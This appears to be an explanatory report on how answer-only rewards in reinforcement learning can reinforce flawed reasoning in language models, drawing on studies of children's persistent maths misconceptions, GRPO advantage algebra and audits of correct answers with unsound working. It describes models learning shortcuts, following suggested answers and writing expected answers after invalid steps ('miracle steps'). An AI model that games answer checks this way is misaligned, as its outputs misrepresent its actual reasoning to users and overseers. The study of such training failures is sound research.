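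These undergraduates were good at mathematics, with average test scores around the 89th percentile. The childhood habit had apparently persisted alongside a correct understanding. Chesney and McNeil (2014), in *Activation of Operational Thinking During Arithmetic Practice Hinders Learning And Transfer*, found that it could also interfere with new learning. Over two weeks, 62 students practised unfamiliar multiplication tables such as the 17 times table. Some saw phrases like "multiplies to" instead of the equals sign in most problems. These students gained less fluency with the tables and related problems than students who saw "is equivalent to" or the ordinary sign.

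Chesney and McNeil also report that university students who went to elementary school in Asia rarely add up all the numbers, even after tasks meant to prompt it. This suggests that the habit comes from schooling, though schools in Asia and America differ in many other ways.

If ordinary sums strengthen the habit, children should get worse at these equations as they do more arithmetic. The University of Notre Dame's *A mathematical problem that just doesn’t add up* describes two studies by McNeil in which performance did fall between the ages of 7 and 9, then improved between 9 and 11. The early decline is hard to explain if children only lack some ability that grows with age. But the later improvement shows that the habit does not stop most children from learning.

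### Changing the practice problems

In *A Change–Resistance Account of Children's Difficulties Understanding Mathematical Equivalence* (2014), McNeil attributes these difficulties to narrow experience with arithmetic. If this is right, more varied practice should reduce them, so the most direct test with children is to change what they practise.

In *Benefits of Practicing 4 = 2 + 2*, McNeil, Fyfe and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned children to practise addition in the usual format or with the calculation on the right, as in __ = 3 + 4. The comparison covered 60 children in grades 1 to 3. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, gave the trial its highest rating for design.

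| Outcome | Usual format | Calculation on the right | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the equals sign | 0.03 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Solving equations | 0.33 | 1.43 | Yes |
| Solving equations with feedback | 1.30 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Remembering equations accurately | 0.87 | 1.47 | No |

Children who practised in the usual format did much worse, so practising a narrow range of problems can do harm compared with practising a slightly broader one. Feedback did not close the gap, which was 1.10 points without it and 1.03 with it. The gap might have widened with feedback if the usual format had made the habit harder to correct, but it stayed about the same.

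A child who adds up every number still gets __ = 3 + 4 right, so children in both groups could earn full marks with the old procedure. The group that practised with the new format still learned more about the equals sign, because the format broke the expectation that the answer always comes last. The trial therefore can't show that rewarding a wrong procedure makes children keep it.

McNeil, Fyfe and Dunwiddie (2015) gave children either a standard arithmetic workbook or one with modified practice. The children with the modified workbook understood equations better, and still did five to six months after the practice ended. They were no less fluent at arithmetic. McNeil told the University of Notre Dame that it would be "silly" for schools to give up arithmetic practice, and she recommends more variety instead.

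Johannes, Davenport and colleagues report in *Promoting Children's Relational Understanding of Equivalence* that a number of students still failed to reach proficiency after practice in this format. Researchers then built a programme that added other activities, and *Leveraging Technology to Improve Second Graders' Understanding of Equivalence* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an online version. Students who used it solved more equations than students who took 32 other online lessons. Their understanding of the equals sign did not improve significantly more, so their higher scores on the equations were not clear evidence of better understanding.

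### Do wrong rules last?

Steinle and Stacey tested many of the same students repeatedly over several years to track their misconceptions about decimals. How long a misconception lasted depended on the misconception and the student's age. Some students kept the same wrong rule from one test to the next, and others moved to a different one. Across year groups, the belief that longer decimals are larger nearly disappeared by Year 10, while the belief that shorter decimals are larger was about as common in Year 10 as in Year 4.

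Subtraction bugs are less stable. Kurt VanLehn, who helped compile the catalogue of bugs, retested students within days and found that many had changed bugs, even though nobody had taught them subtraction in between. Brown and VanLehn's theory can explain this. A student who doesn't know how to borrow from a zero gets stuck each time and improvises, so the student may skip the borrowing one day and borrow from a different column another day.

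Children's methods vary in other tasks too. A column in American Educator (2008) notes that a child may do the same task in two different ways on successive days. A researcher who counts only one named bug could therefore wrongly conclude that a student has improved, when the student has only switched to a different workaround for the same gap. Researchers could make the same mistake with a language model if they track only one flawed procedure.

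VanLehn's finding also counts against the idea that marks firmly attach students to whichever rule earned them, because many bugs that often give correct answers are unstable. The decimal rules may last longer because they come from a belief about what decimals mean, such as that the digits after the point form a whole number, rather than from getting stuck on a problem.

### Unproductive success

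In the 2016 paper *Examining Productive Failure, Productive Success, Unproductive Failure, and Unproductive Success in Learning*, Manu Kapur separates how well students perform at first from how much they learn in the longer term. He uses "unproductive success" for good early performance with little lasting learning, as when a student memorises a procedure without understanding it. In "productive failure", students struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them the method, usually fail to solve it, and then learn more from the lesson that follows.

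Benny's progress through his mastery tests would count as unproductive success, but that label describes a result without explaining it. A student may do well at first and learn little because the early success discouraged further thought, or because nobody explained the idea. Distinguishing unproductive success from the productive kind requires a later test with questions on which the memorised procedure fails.

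### How teachers mark unclear reasoning

Whether asking students to show their working solves this problem depends on how teachers grade the working. For *Grading Student Problem Solutions* (2004), Charles Henderson and colleagues interviewed physics instructors and asked them to grade several solutions to one problem. Two of the solutions reached the correct answer. One explained each step, revealing two mistakes that cancelled out. The other showed very little working, but what it showed was consistent with the same two mistakes.

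The instructors generally said they wanted to see students' reasoning, but many were reluctant to take marks off the short solution because it might have been correct. Some read into it sound reasoning that the student had not written down. Henderson and colleagues describe this as a question of who bears the burden of proof. Many instructors felt they needed evidence of a mistake before deducting marks, and the short solution contained none.

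Under that rule, a student who explains more can get a lower grade. Students who notice this have a reason to write less, even if the instructor tells them to show their work. An instructor can remove this incentive by putting the burden of proof on the student and giving full marks only for reasoning on the page. The interviews don't show how students respond to the grades.

### Trials of marking schemes

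Controlled comparisons of marking schemes have produced mixed results. Scott Bonham and colleagues (2003) compared university physics classes that did the same kind of textbook homework either on paper, which graders marked by hand, or online, where a computer checked only the answers. They found no significant differences between the groups in exams, conceptual tests or laboratory work. If marking answers alone entrenched bad methods, the online students should have done worse in exams.

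This null result is evidence against a large harm, but it has more than one possible explanation. The computer responded immediately and let students try again, while paper homework came back later, so quick feedback may have made up for the lack of comments on the working. Both groups also had the same lectures and took the same exams, so homework marks were only one influence on how they learned.

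Emily Fyfe and colleagues (2012) compared feedback on answers with feedback on methods. Before a short lesson, children solved 12 equations such as 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __. Some were told whether their answer was right, some were told whether their method was right, and others got no feedback. Feedback helped children who did not yet know a correct method, but those who already knew one learned more without it. The type of feedback made little difference, as expected on equations like these, because a child who adds up all the numbers gets a wrong answer. Feedback on methods has its main advantage on coincidence items, where a wrong method gives the right answer.

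*How Children Change Their Minds* (Alibali, 1999) compared children who received no help, children who were told only whether their answers were right, and children who also received instruction. Those who received instruction were especially likely to develop new methods. Children can learn from a mark that their method has failed, but they still have to find a better one.

Another approach is to mark the reasons. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger (2002) used geometry software that required some students to name the rule behind each step and showed them whether they were right. These students later gave better explanations and did better on unfamiliar problems than students who had only solved problems. The software checked each reason against a fixed set of rules, which avoided the physics instructors' difficulty of judging vague or incomplete explanations.

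Just asking for explanations is less reliable. Percival Matthews and Bethany Rittle-Johnson (2009) taught children what the equals sign means, then asked half of them to explain solutions as they practised. The explanations brought no clear extra benefit. Explaining can even get in the way. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) interrupted people working on puzzles that need a sudden insight. People who had to describe their strategies during the interruption solved fewer puzzles than people who did something unrelated. The study measured success on those puzzles, so it doesn't show that explaining is bad for learning a procedure like subtraction.

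### Students who game the software

Some students get right answers without using any mathematical procedure. Ryan Baker and colleagues (2004) watched students in classrooms use tutoring software that moved them on once they had entered the correct answers. Some students typed one answer after another until the software accepted one. Others clicked through the hints until the last one gave the answer away. The researchers call this "gaming the system".

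Baker and colleagues found that gaming the software was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they recorded, including chatting with classmates. Students who often gamed the software scored substantially lower on a later test than students who never did, even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. The researchers did not assign anyone to game the software, so the low scores could partly reflect students' anxiety or sense of helplessness, which might cause both the gaming and the poor learning.

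Unlike Benny, a student who games an exercise by trying every option doesn't necessarily believe anything false about mathematics, and may have learned nothing that needs correcting. Removing the hints and unlimited attempts would stop the gaming, but it wouldn't stop Benny from writing 5/10 as 1.5.

### Does plain right-or-wrong feedback help?

Teachers mark answers because students need to know when they are wrong. Fyfe and colleagues' study supports this for children who don't yet know a correct method. The amount of information in the feedback also matters. Fabienne van der Kleij and colleagues (2015) combined 40 studies of computer-based feedback and found that telling students only whether they were right had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, close to zero. Giving them the correct answer raised the effect to 0.32, and adding an explanation raised it to 0.49.

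In these studies, marking answers often helps students, especially if they see the correct ones, and the average effect shows no sign of general harm. But the studies do not separate questions where a student's misconception produces a wrong answer from questions where it still produces the right one. Feedback could help on the first kind and strengthen the misconception on the second, and the average effect would still be positive if the help outweighed the harm.

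### Amplified, preserved or hardened?

The human evidence supports amplification in the short term. Practising ordinary sums made undergraduates more likely to add up all the numbers, and practising the long water-jar method made people use it more. These experiments varied the practice but not the grading, so they can't separate the effect of reward from that of repetition. The distinction matters more for a model than it may for a student, because in RLVR the reward determines which attempts training strengthens.

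Preservation has the broadest support. Competent adults still fall back on a childhood reading of the equals sign, and some students keep a decimal misconception for years. VanLehn's unstable bugs are the main evidence against it, though even in those cases a gap in knowledge may remain after the bug changes.

The evidence for hardening is weaker. The children who learned little from a lesson on equations had not been randomly assigned to their habits, and the water-jar groups were small. A proper test would reward a wrong rule in one group of students and not in another. Few researchers would want to do that to children, but they can run such a test on language models.

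## The mathematics of when answer-only rewards favour a flawed procedure

Simple algebra shows when an answer-only reward will make a flawed procedure more common. Suppose a model has two procedures for a certain kind of question. It uses the sound procedure in a share p of its attempts and the flawed one in the remaining 1 - p. The sound procedure gives the correct answer with probability alpha, and the flawed one with probability beta. Alpha may be below 1 because a model can choose the sound procedure and then make an arithmetic mistake.

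Psychometricians, who build statistical models of test results, work with the same two numbers. In the DINA model, a standard method for inferring students' skills from their answers, beta is the "guess" rate, the chance that a student who lacks a necessary skill still answers correctly. The "slip" rate is 1 - alpha, the chance that a student who has every necessary skill answers incorrectly. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which some tutoring programs use to judge when a student has learned a skill, uses the same two rates. The word "guess" doesn't fit wrong rules well, though, because a student who applies "make it negative" to (-8) - (-5) isn't guessing and will get the question right every time.

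### Beating the average

A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so sound attempts earn alpha on average and flawed attempts earn beta. In a large group of attempts at one question, the average reward is:

p × alpha + (1 - p) × beta

Leave aside for now GRPO's division by the standard deviation. An attempt's advantage is then its reward minus this average, which comes to:

- sound procedure: (1 - p)(alpha - beta)
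- flawed procedure: -p(alpha - beta)

Since p and 1 - p are both positive, the sign of alpha - beta determines which procedure training strengthens. If the sound procedure succeeds more often, its attempts have a positive advantage on average and flawed attempts a negative one. If the flawed procedure succeeds more often, the signs swap. If they succeed equally often, the reward favours neither.

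When alpha exceeds beta, training favours the sound procedure even if the model usually uses the flawed one. If the model uses the sound procedure in only 1% of attempts, each of those attempts has an advantage of nearly alpha - beta, but there are so few that the model learns slowly. The total push towards the sound procedure is its share of attempts times its advantage, or p(1 - p)(alpha - beta), which is about 21 times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.3.

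### How many coincidence items it takes

Suppose p = 0.3, alpha = 0.9, and a wrong rule gives the right answer on a share q of the training questions. Beta then equals q over the whole set.

| Share of coincidence items (q) | alpha - beta | Advantage of sound attempts | Advantage of flawed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.28 | -0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.07 | -0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
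| 0.95 | -0.05 | -0.035 | +0.015 |

At q = 0.90, the wrong rule succeeds as often as the sound procedure. Above that value, the model does better with the wrong rule, because the rule fails on fewer questions than the model gets wrong through occasional slips in the sound procedure.

Only the questions on which the model might use the rule count towards q, so q can be very high even if the wrong rule would not work on 90% of the whole training set. Thousands of geometry problems do nothing to discourage a wrong rule about subtracting negative numbers. For the student in Brown and VanLehn's example who practises borrowing only on two-column subtractions, q is 1.

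The tipping point also falls as questions get harder. If a model's sound reasoning reaches the right answer only 30% of the time, a wrong rule that works 40% of the time will earn more reward. Wen and colleagues point out that base models can guess correct answers to hard mathematics questions when the answer has a simple form, so hard questions with easily guessed answers may be as risky as easy drills.

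### What the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is the square root of m(1 - m), where m is the group's average reward. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so the division enlarges advantages most in those groups.

In the illustration, 97% of the attempts in a coincidence item's group are correct, because the wrong rule always gives the right answer on these items. Only 27% are correct for a discriminating item, where the wrong rule never gives the right answer.

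| | Coincidence item | Discriminating item |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Sound attempts, before dividing | -0.07 | +0.63 |
| Sound attempts, after dividing | -0.41 | +1.42 |
| Flawed attempts, before dividing | +0.03 | -0.27 |
| Flawed attempts, after dividing | +0.18 | -0.61 |

Dividing multiplies the advantages by nearly 6 on coincidence items but by little more than 2 on discriminating items, so coincidence items gain weight relative to discriminating items. The two now balance when q × 0.41 = (1 - q) × 1.42, which gives q = 0.78. The wrong rule therefore needs to work on 78% of the items to break even, down from 90%.

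That figure is for large groups. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, about 61% of the groups on coincidence items would have no wrong answers. Those groups have no effect on training, so coincidence items lose some of their extra weight, and the tipping point rises to about 0.85.

The tipping point also depends on p. In large groups, it is close to 0.75 when the model rarely uses the sound procedure and close to 0.90 when the model nearly always does. So two models trained on the same questions can move in opposite directions. If q is 0.80, a model that starts out using the sound procedure in 30% of attempts will drift towards the wrong rule, and one that starts at 70% will drift away from it. Without the division, both would drift towards the sound procedure.

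The division lowers the tipping point, and so helps the wrong rule, only when the sound procedure succeeds more than half the time. If alpha is 0.3 and p is still 0.3, the division raises the tipping point from 0.30 to about 0.38.

### Wen and colleagues' theorem

Wen and colleagues use this kind of algebra to argue that answer-only rewards encourage sound reasoning. Their main assumption, which they call the Logic Prior, is that a correct chain of thought is more likely than an incorrect one to lead to a correct answer (alpha is greater than beta). They assume this because they believe pretraining has already given the model a good deal of knowledge and logic. They also assume that the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

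Theorem 1 in their paper states that under these assumptions, correct chains of thought have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative expected advantage. The proof divides the two formulas above by the standard deviation, which is positive and so can't change their signs. From this they conclude that the probability of a correct chain of thought rises with each round of training.

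The signs follow from the theorem's assumptions, but the steady rise also requires an idealised update in which side effects on other solutions don't matter. A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each solution. All its solutions depend on the same parameters, so an update that strengthens one solution also changes others, including some with the opposite advantage.

Wen and colleagues also expect the process to speed up. They argue that as training continues, alpha rises because the model reasons better and beta falls because it loses its biases, so the gap between them widens. This argument isn't part of the proof, and beta could instead rise, for example if the model learns to carry out a wrong rule more reliably.

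They concede that the Logic Prior may not always hold. A base model may have biases and factual errors from pretraining, and if these appear in chains of thought that reach the right answer, training can reinforce them. They suspect that this is why R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed languages. That explanation is doubtful, because a solution that mixes English and Chinese can still be sound. The answer check doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning, so the mixing could arise without a flawed procedure. They also say that the theorem covers only how training proceeds and doesn't guarantee that the model will reason well on new questions.

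The theorem applies to one question at a time, and never to a coincidence item, where beta is 1. Even if it holds on every other question in the training set, it does not determine what the model learns overall, which depends on the mix of questions.

### Does a slip count as flawed reasoning?

The Logic Prior is easier to satisfy under some definitions of correct reasoning than others. Wen and colleagues define a correct chain of thought as one whose logic is necessary, accurate and leads to the true answer, and they instruct the AI model that judges solutions to look for calculation errors, among other flaws. A model that chooses the right method but makes a calculation error therefore counts as having reasoned incorrectly. This makes alpha close to 1 almost by definition, so beta can hardly exceed it.

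This can hide a wrong rule that is becoming more common. Suppose the model attempts the coincidence item in the illustration 1,000 times. It uses the sound method correctly in 270 attempts, makes a mistake with it in 30, and uses the wrong rule in 700. Only the 30 attempts with mistakes give wrong answers.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage, before dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 270 sound, no mistakes | 1 | +0.03 |
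| 30 sound method with a slip | 0 | -0.97 |
| 700 wrong rule | 1 | +0.03 |

These attempts fit the theorem when they are sorted by whether the written reasoning contains an error. The 270 clean solutions have an advantage of +0.03, and the other 730 average about -0.01. Sorting them by method gives the opposite result. The 300 attempts with the sound method average -0.07, while the 700 with the wrong rule have +0.03. When the model makes an error while using the sound method, training also discourages the words in which it chose that method.

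Both ways of sorting are legitimate. Looking for errors in the text helps predict whether the model's solutions will contain fewer errors on these questions, while looking at the method helps predict how the model will do on (-5) - (-8).

### When every attempt is correct

A wrong rule can also survive without being reinforced. If every attempt in a group reaches the correct answer, every advantage is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages any of the attempts, whether their reasoning is flawed or sound.

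How much this matters depends on the item. On a discriminating item, a group with only correct answers contains no attempts by the wrong rule, so there is nothing to correct. If one of 16 attempts uses the wrong rule, it is severely penalised with an advantage of -3.87. On a coincidence item, every attempt in the group may use the wrong rule and still get the same reward as if it had used the right one.

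Training on other questions can still change how the model answers this one. A penalty for drifting from the reference model may also change it, but the penalty pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, including its flaws. More rounds on the same coincidence items won't remove the rule. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found flawed reasoning behind many correct answers to questions their model had otherwise mastered.

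The advantages are also all zero when every attempt fails. This happens on a discriminating item if the model has come to use a wrong rule in every attempt. The reward can penalise the rule only if the model sometimes tries something else that works.

### Flawed procedures as traits

The two-procedure model is a special case of a more general result. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study what happens to any trait of a model's responses that the reward doesn't target. They give each response a score for how strongly it shows the trait. They also calculate a weight for each response, which is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait score is then:

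covariance of weight and score + average of (weight × change in score)

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If a trait depends only on the text of a response, the second part is zero, because the update doesn't change any given response's score. Only the covariance is left, so the trait becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to gain probability.

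This applies to a wrong rule if a response scores 1 when it uses the rule and 0 when it doesn't. If each response gains or loses probability in proportion to its advantage, the covariance is proportional to -p(1 - p)(alpha - beta). This is the earlier result, but the general equation works for any number of procedures.

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a simulated model with 512 questions and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended on each response's hidden quality. The trait did not affect the reward, but the researchers varied how common it was among high-quality responses. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

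They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Following the suggestion is a flawed procedure, and its beta is how often the suggestions are right. The researchers set beta at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% and trained three copies of the model at each level. Afterwards they tested whether wrong suggestions changed the models' answers.

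| How often suggestions were right in training | Copies that followed almost every wrong suggestion afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The pattern broadly fits the algebra, since training favoured the flawed procedure only when its beta was fairly high. But copies that trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. If alpha could reach 0.99, why did training ever favour following suggestions that were right only half or three-quarters of the time?

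A likely answer is that the model wasn't good at arithmetic when training began. Early on, a suggestion that was right 75% of the time may have been more reliable than the model's own working. Once all eight attempts in a group followed the suggestion, they were all right or all wrong, so the advantages were zero. Training then gave the model no push back towards doing the arithmetic, even though arithmetic would eventually have earned more reward. Chance in the early rounds could explain why copies with equally accurate suggestions ended up so differently. On this reading, the outcome depends on alpha while the two procedures are competing, which may be much lower than the alpha the model could reach later.

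The Price equation matched the measured changes closely, with an average error below 0.016 by the end of training. This is weaker evidence for a theory of learning than it sounds, because the equation is true by definition and using it requires knowing how each response's probability changed. The test shows that researchers can estimate the equation well from a sample. Soubki and colleagues call it an accounting method, not a way to forecast training.

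*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it across several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. They are mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, and they want measurements that can settle debates now conducted mostly in words. The dispute over flawed reasoning is partly a debate of this kind. A wrong rule may spread during training because it earns more reward than the alternatives or for some other reason, and the remedy depends on which.

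### When the shortcut is easier to learn

If a wrong rule and a sound procedure both succeed on every training question, they earn the same reward, and the two-procedure model doesn't predict which one the AI system will learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that the system will tend to learn whichever is easier, and that this is usually the shortcut.

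They divide the content of a question into three parts. The causal feature is the logic that someone needs to work out the answer. The shortcut feature is a pattern that goes with the right answer only in the training data, such as the length of a sentence or a certain word. The rest is noise. Their theory then depends on two assumptions:

- On the training questions, once you know the shortcut, knowing the real logic doesn't help you predict the reward. They call this screening.
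- The shortcut is much easier to learn, which they measure by the number of examples a model needs to learn it from a random starting point.

They conclude from these assumptions that a model can earn nearly the full reward with an internal representation that contains only the shortcut, and that training will tend to produce such a representation. The first conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the second mostly restates the assumption that training favours whatever is easier to learn. That assumption is also less secure for language models than for a network that starts from random weights. A base model has already been trained on a lot of correct mathematics, so the sound procedure may be easier for it to learn.

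Chen and colleagues then derive a limit on how well such a model can do on new questions. They group questions by the reasoning they require and define semantic coverage, written as eta, as the portion of this space where the training shortcuts still work. Where the shortcuts fail, the model has an average loss of at least delta. Its expected loss on new questions is therefore at least:

(1 - eta) × delta

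The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. If a shortcut works for 80% of the kinds of question and always fails on the rest, a model that uses it will get at least 20% wrong, whether it trained on a thousand questions or a million more like them. A developer therefore can't rely on more data of the same kind to correct bad reasoning.

However, the proof assumes a model that relies entirely on the shortcut. It shows what such a model will get wrong, but not that answer-only training produces one. It also applies only while the new training questions resemble the old ones. A single kind of question on which the shortcut fails breaks the screening assumption, because a model that uses only the shortcut then loses some reward. In the two-procedure model, q determines how much reward it loses and whether that loss is enough to stop answer-only rewards from favouring the shortcut.

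A third theorem shows that process rewards, which check every step, rule out any shortcut that can't produce valid intermediate steps. The theorem doesn't cover wrong rules that do produce valid steps, such as borrowing from the leftmost digit, which gives valid steps on 73 - 26.

Chen and colleagues test their theory with counterfactual mathematics problems, designed to show whether a model reasons from the given premises or recites rules learned in pretraining. Because the habit of reciting these rules comes from pretraining, a model that fails such a problem might also have failed it before reinforcement learning. To attribute the failure to the reward, a researcher would need to compare the model before and after that training.

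### More than one way to be wrong

Real models have more than two procedures, and this weakens the reassurance in Wen and colleagues' theorem. A procedure gains whenever it beats the group's average, even if a better one exists. Suppose a model uses three approaches to a question early in training:

| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Advantage, before dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure | 10% | 0.90 | +0.63 |
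| Wrong rule that often works | 30% | 0.50 | +0.23 |
| Other errors | 60% | 0.05 | -0.22 |

The average reward is 0.27. If the wrong rule and the other errors are grouped together as flawed reasoning, their success rate is 0.20 and their advantage is -0.07, consistent with the theorem. But training reinforces the wrong rule because it gives the right answer much more often than the other errors do. Training starts to make the rule less likely only when the average reward passes 0.50. This fits Ding and colleagues' view of flawed-but-correct answers as stepping stones. To move past the wrong rule, the model has to keep using the sound procedure often enough for the average reward to rise.

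Deciding which attempts are sound is also difficult. Wen and colleagues had an AI model judge each chain of thought three times, and counted the results in three ways: at least one pass, a majority of passes, or three passes. If the judge wrongly passes a flawed chain 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass that chain all three times in 0.8% of cases and at least once in 49%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because the same model makes all three judgements and may miss the same error each time. Some of Imran and Bulathwela's graders seemed to treat a right answer as a sign of right reasoning. A judge that did this would make alpha look higher and beta look lower than they are.

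### Different questions, different odds

Alpha and beta vary from question to question. The DINA model allows for this by estimating a separate guess and slip rate for each question. Researchers who use it also commonly require that students with the necessary skills be more likely to answer correctly than students without them, which is the same condition as the Logic Prior. A coincidence item breaks that requirement for a student who uses a wrong rule.

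Pooling questions can give the wrong sign. Imagine that a model mostly uses sound reasoning on hard questions and a wrong rule on easy ones:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure succeeds | 95% | 40% | 51% |
| Wrong rule succeeds | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Share of sound attempts | 20% | 80% | |
| Share of wrong-rule attempts | 80% | 20% | |

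The sound procedure has a higher success rate on both kinds of question, but the wrong rule has a much higher rate overall because the model uses it mostly on the easy ones. This doesn't affect GRPO, which compares each attempt only with others at the same question. It would mislead a researcher who pooled thousands of solutions and compared the success rates of the sound and flawed ones. To check the Logic Prior, the researcher has to compare them question by question.

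The tipping-point calculations also assume that the model uses the wrong rule equally often on coincidence and discriminating items. A model might instead learn to tell them apart and use the rule only where it works. It would then earn full marks in training with a procedure that is wrong in general, and its mistakes would appear only on new questions that look like coincidence items but aren't.

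This algebra cannot represent hardening in the strict sense, because two models with the same p, alpha and beta respond identically to corrective training in these equations, whatever their history. Only an experiment can show whether real models do. A wrong rule that has become very common is slow to remove, because the model rarely uses a better procedure. If the sound procedure is down to 1% of attempts and works 90% of the time, only about one group of 16 attempts in seven will contain a correct answer to a discriminating item. This would be equally true of a model that had never been rewarded for using the wrong rule.

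## Audits of AI solutions with correct answers

An answer-only reward reinforces flawed reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer. To measure how often this happens in real models, researchers audit solutions by having people or other AI models read the working behind correct answers and decide whether it is sound. On hard problems, audits have found flawed working behind 8% to half of a model's correct answers, depending on the model, the problems and what the auditors count as a flaw.

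### Olympiad problems

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MathOlympiadEval from 204 competition problems, of which 146 require an answer and 58 require a proof. Each problem comes with a solution by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, two open models trained with answer-only rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience labelled the solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review by different experts. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

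| Source of the problems | Problems with an answer | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| All | 146 | 117 (80.1%) | 58 (49.6%) |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of their solutions were sound. None of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems had sound reasoning behind it.

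OpenMathReasoning is an Nvidia dataset that developers use to train other models, so flaws in its solutions could spread to those models. By the figures in the paper's table, 22 of the 52 correct answers (42.3%) had flawed reasoning. The paper's text gives the flawed share of the sampled solutions as 57.7%, but the table lists that figure as the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning, which fits the other counts.

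The counts also give rough values for alpha and beta, the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning. All 58 sound solutions reached the right answer, so alpha is 1. Of the 88 unsound solutions, 59 did, so beta is about 0.67. Alpha is greater than beta, as Wen and colleagues' theorem requires. But the counts pool different problems, with one solution to each, so they can't show whether the condition holds on any particular problem.

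### Incomplete proofs and wrong methods

A beta of 0.67 is surprisingly high, since a wrong method should rarely produce the correct answer to an olympiad problem. Many of the unsound solutions probably used the right idea but skipped part of the proof, or came from a model that had already learned the answer.

The printed examples include very different faults. One problem asks for the largest possible root of x⁵ - 10x³ + ax² + bx + c when all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal and got 4. Guo and colleagues rightly call this a guess, because the model never showed that unequal roots couldn't give a larger value. But 4 is correct, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality proves it in a couple of lines.

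In a triangle problem, the model made a mistake early on and arrived at 5(x - 3)/(x - 5), where x is the length of a side. It then wrote that this expression equals 3, the correct answer to the problem. The expression equals 3 only if x is 0, and a triangle can't have a side of length 0, so no extra proof could repair this solution.

Another example is hardly flawed, because its only errors are in an unnecessary check. The problem describes an intelligence station that has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it didn't use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the question is how likely it is to use A in week 7. The model worked through the weeks one by one and correctly got 61/243. It then checked this with a general formula that had a sign error, and made a second sign error that cancelled the first. The annotators marked the solution as flawed, which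 is right under the rule that every step must be valid, but the answer came from a correct calculation.

An answer-only reward would score all three solutions the same, but the consequences would differ. Rewarding the polynomial solution might teach a model to leave out proofs, while rewarding the triangle solution might teach it to write down the number it expects regardless of the algebra. The published breakdown of errors doesn't separate these cases. Guo and colleagues put 59.8% of the flawed solutions under "logical fallacies", a category for faulty reasoning that doesn't fit the other categories, and 34.1% under guessing.

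### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified flaws in more detail. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an answer-only reward and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate proposed categories of error, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then checked and classified the solutions.

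| Type of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then stating that n² + n is always even |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Writing x = 1003, the right answer, after several confused steps that don't lead to it |
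| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest triangle happens to be |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Getting x = -5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x |

People checked 403 of this model's solutions with correct answers and found flaws in 152 (38%). An AI judge had found flaws in 26% of the solutions with correct answers that Ye and colleagues sampled from another small model.

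One of the model's solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence. In the problem, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of these three steps, the point is at (-7, -1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the steps in the right order but counted each step as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (-7, -1), was still correct because two rounds return any point to where it started. If the problem had used four rounds, the same mistake would have given (-7, 3), and an answer check would have caught it.

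### Answers the model can give without working

In a Miracle Step, the correct result appears although the preceding steps don't lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could already reach the answer some other way. To test this, they had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers.

The correct answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, and for 63% of problems where the model's solution had another type of flaw.

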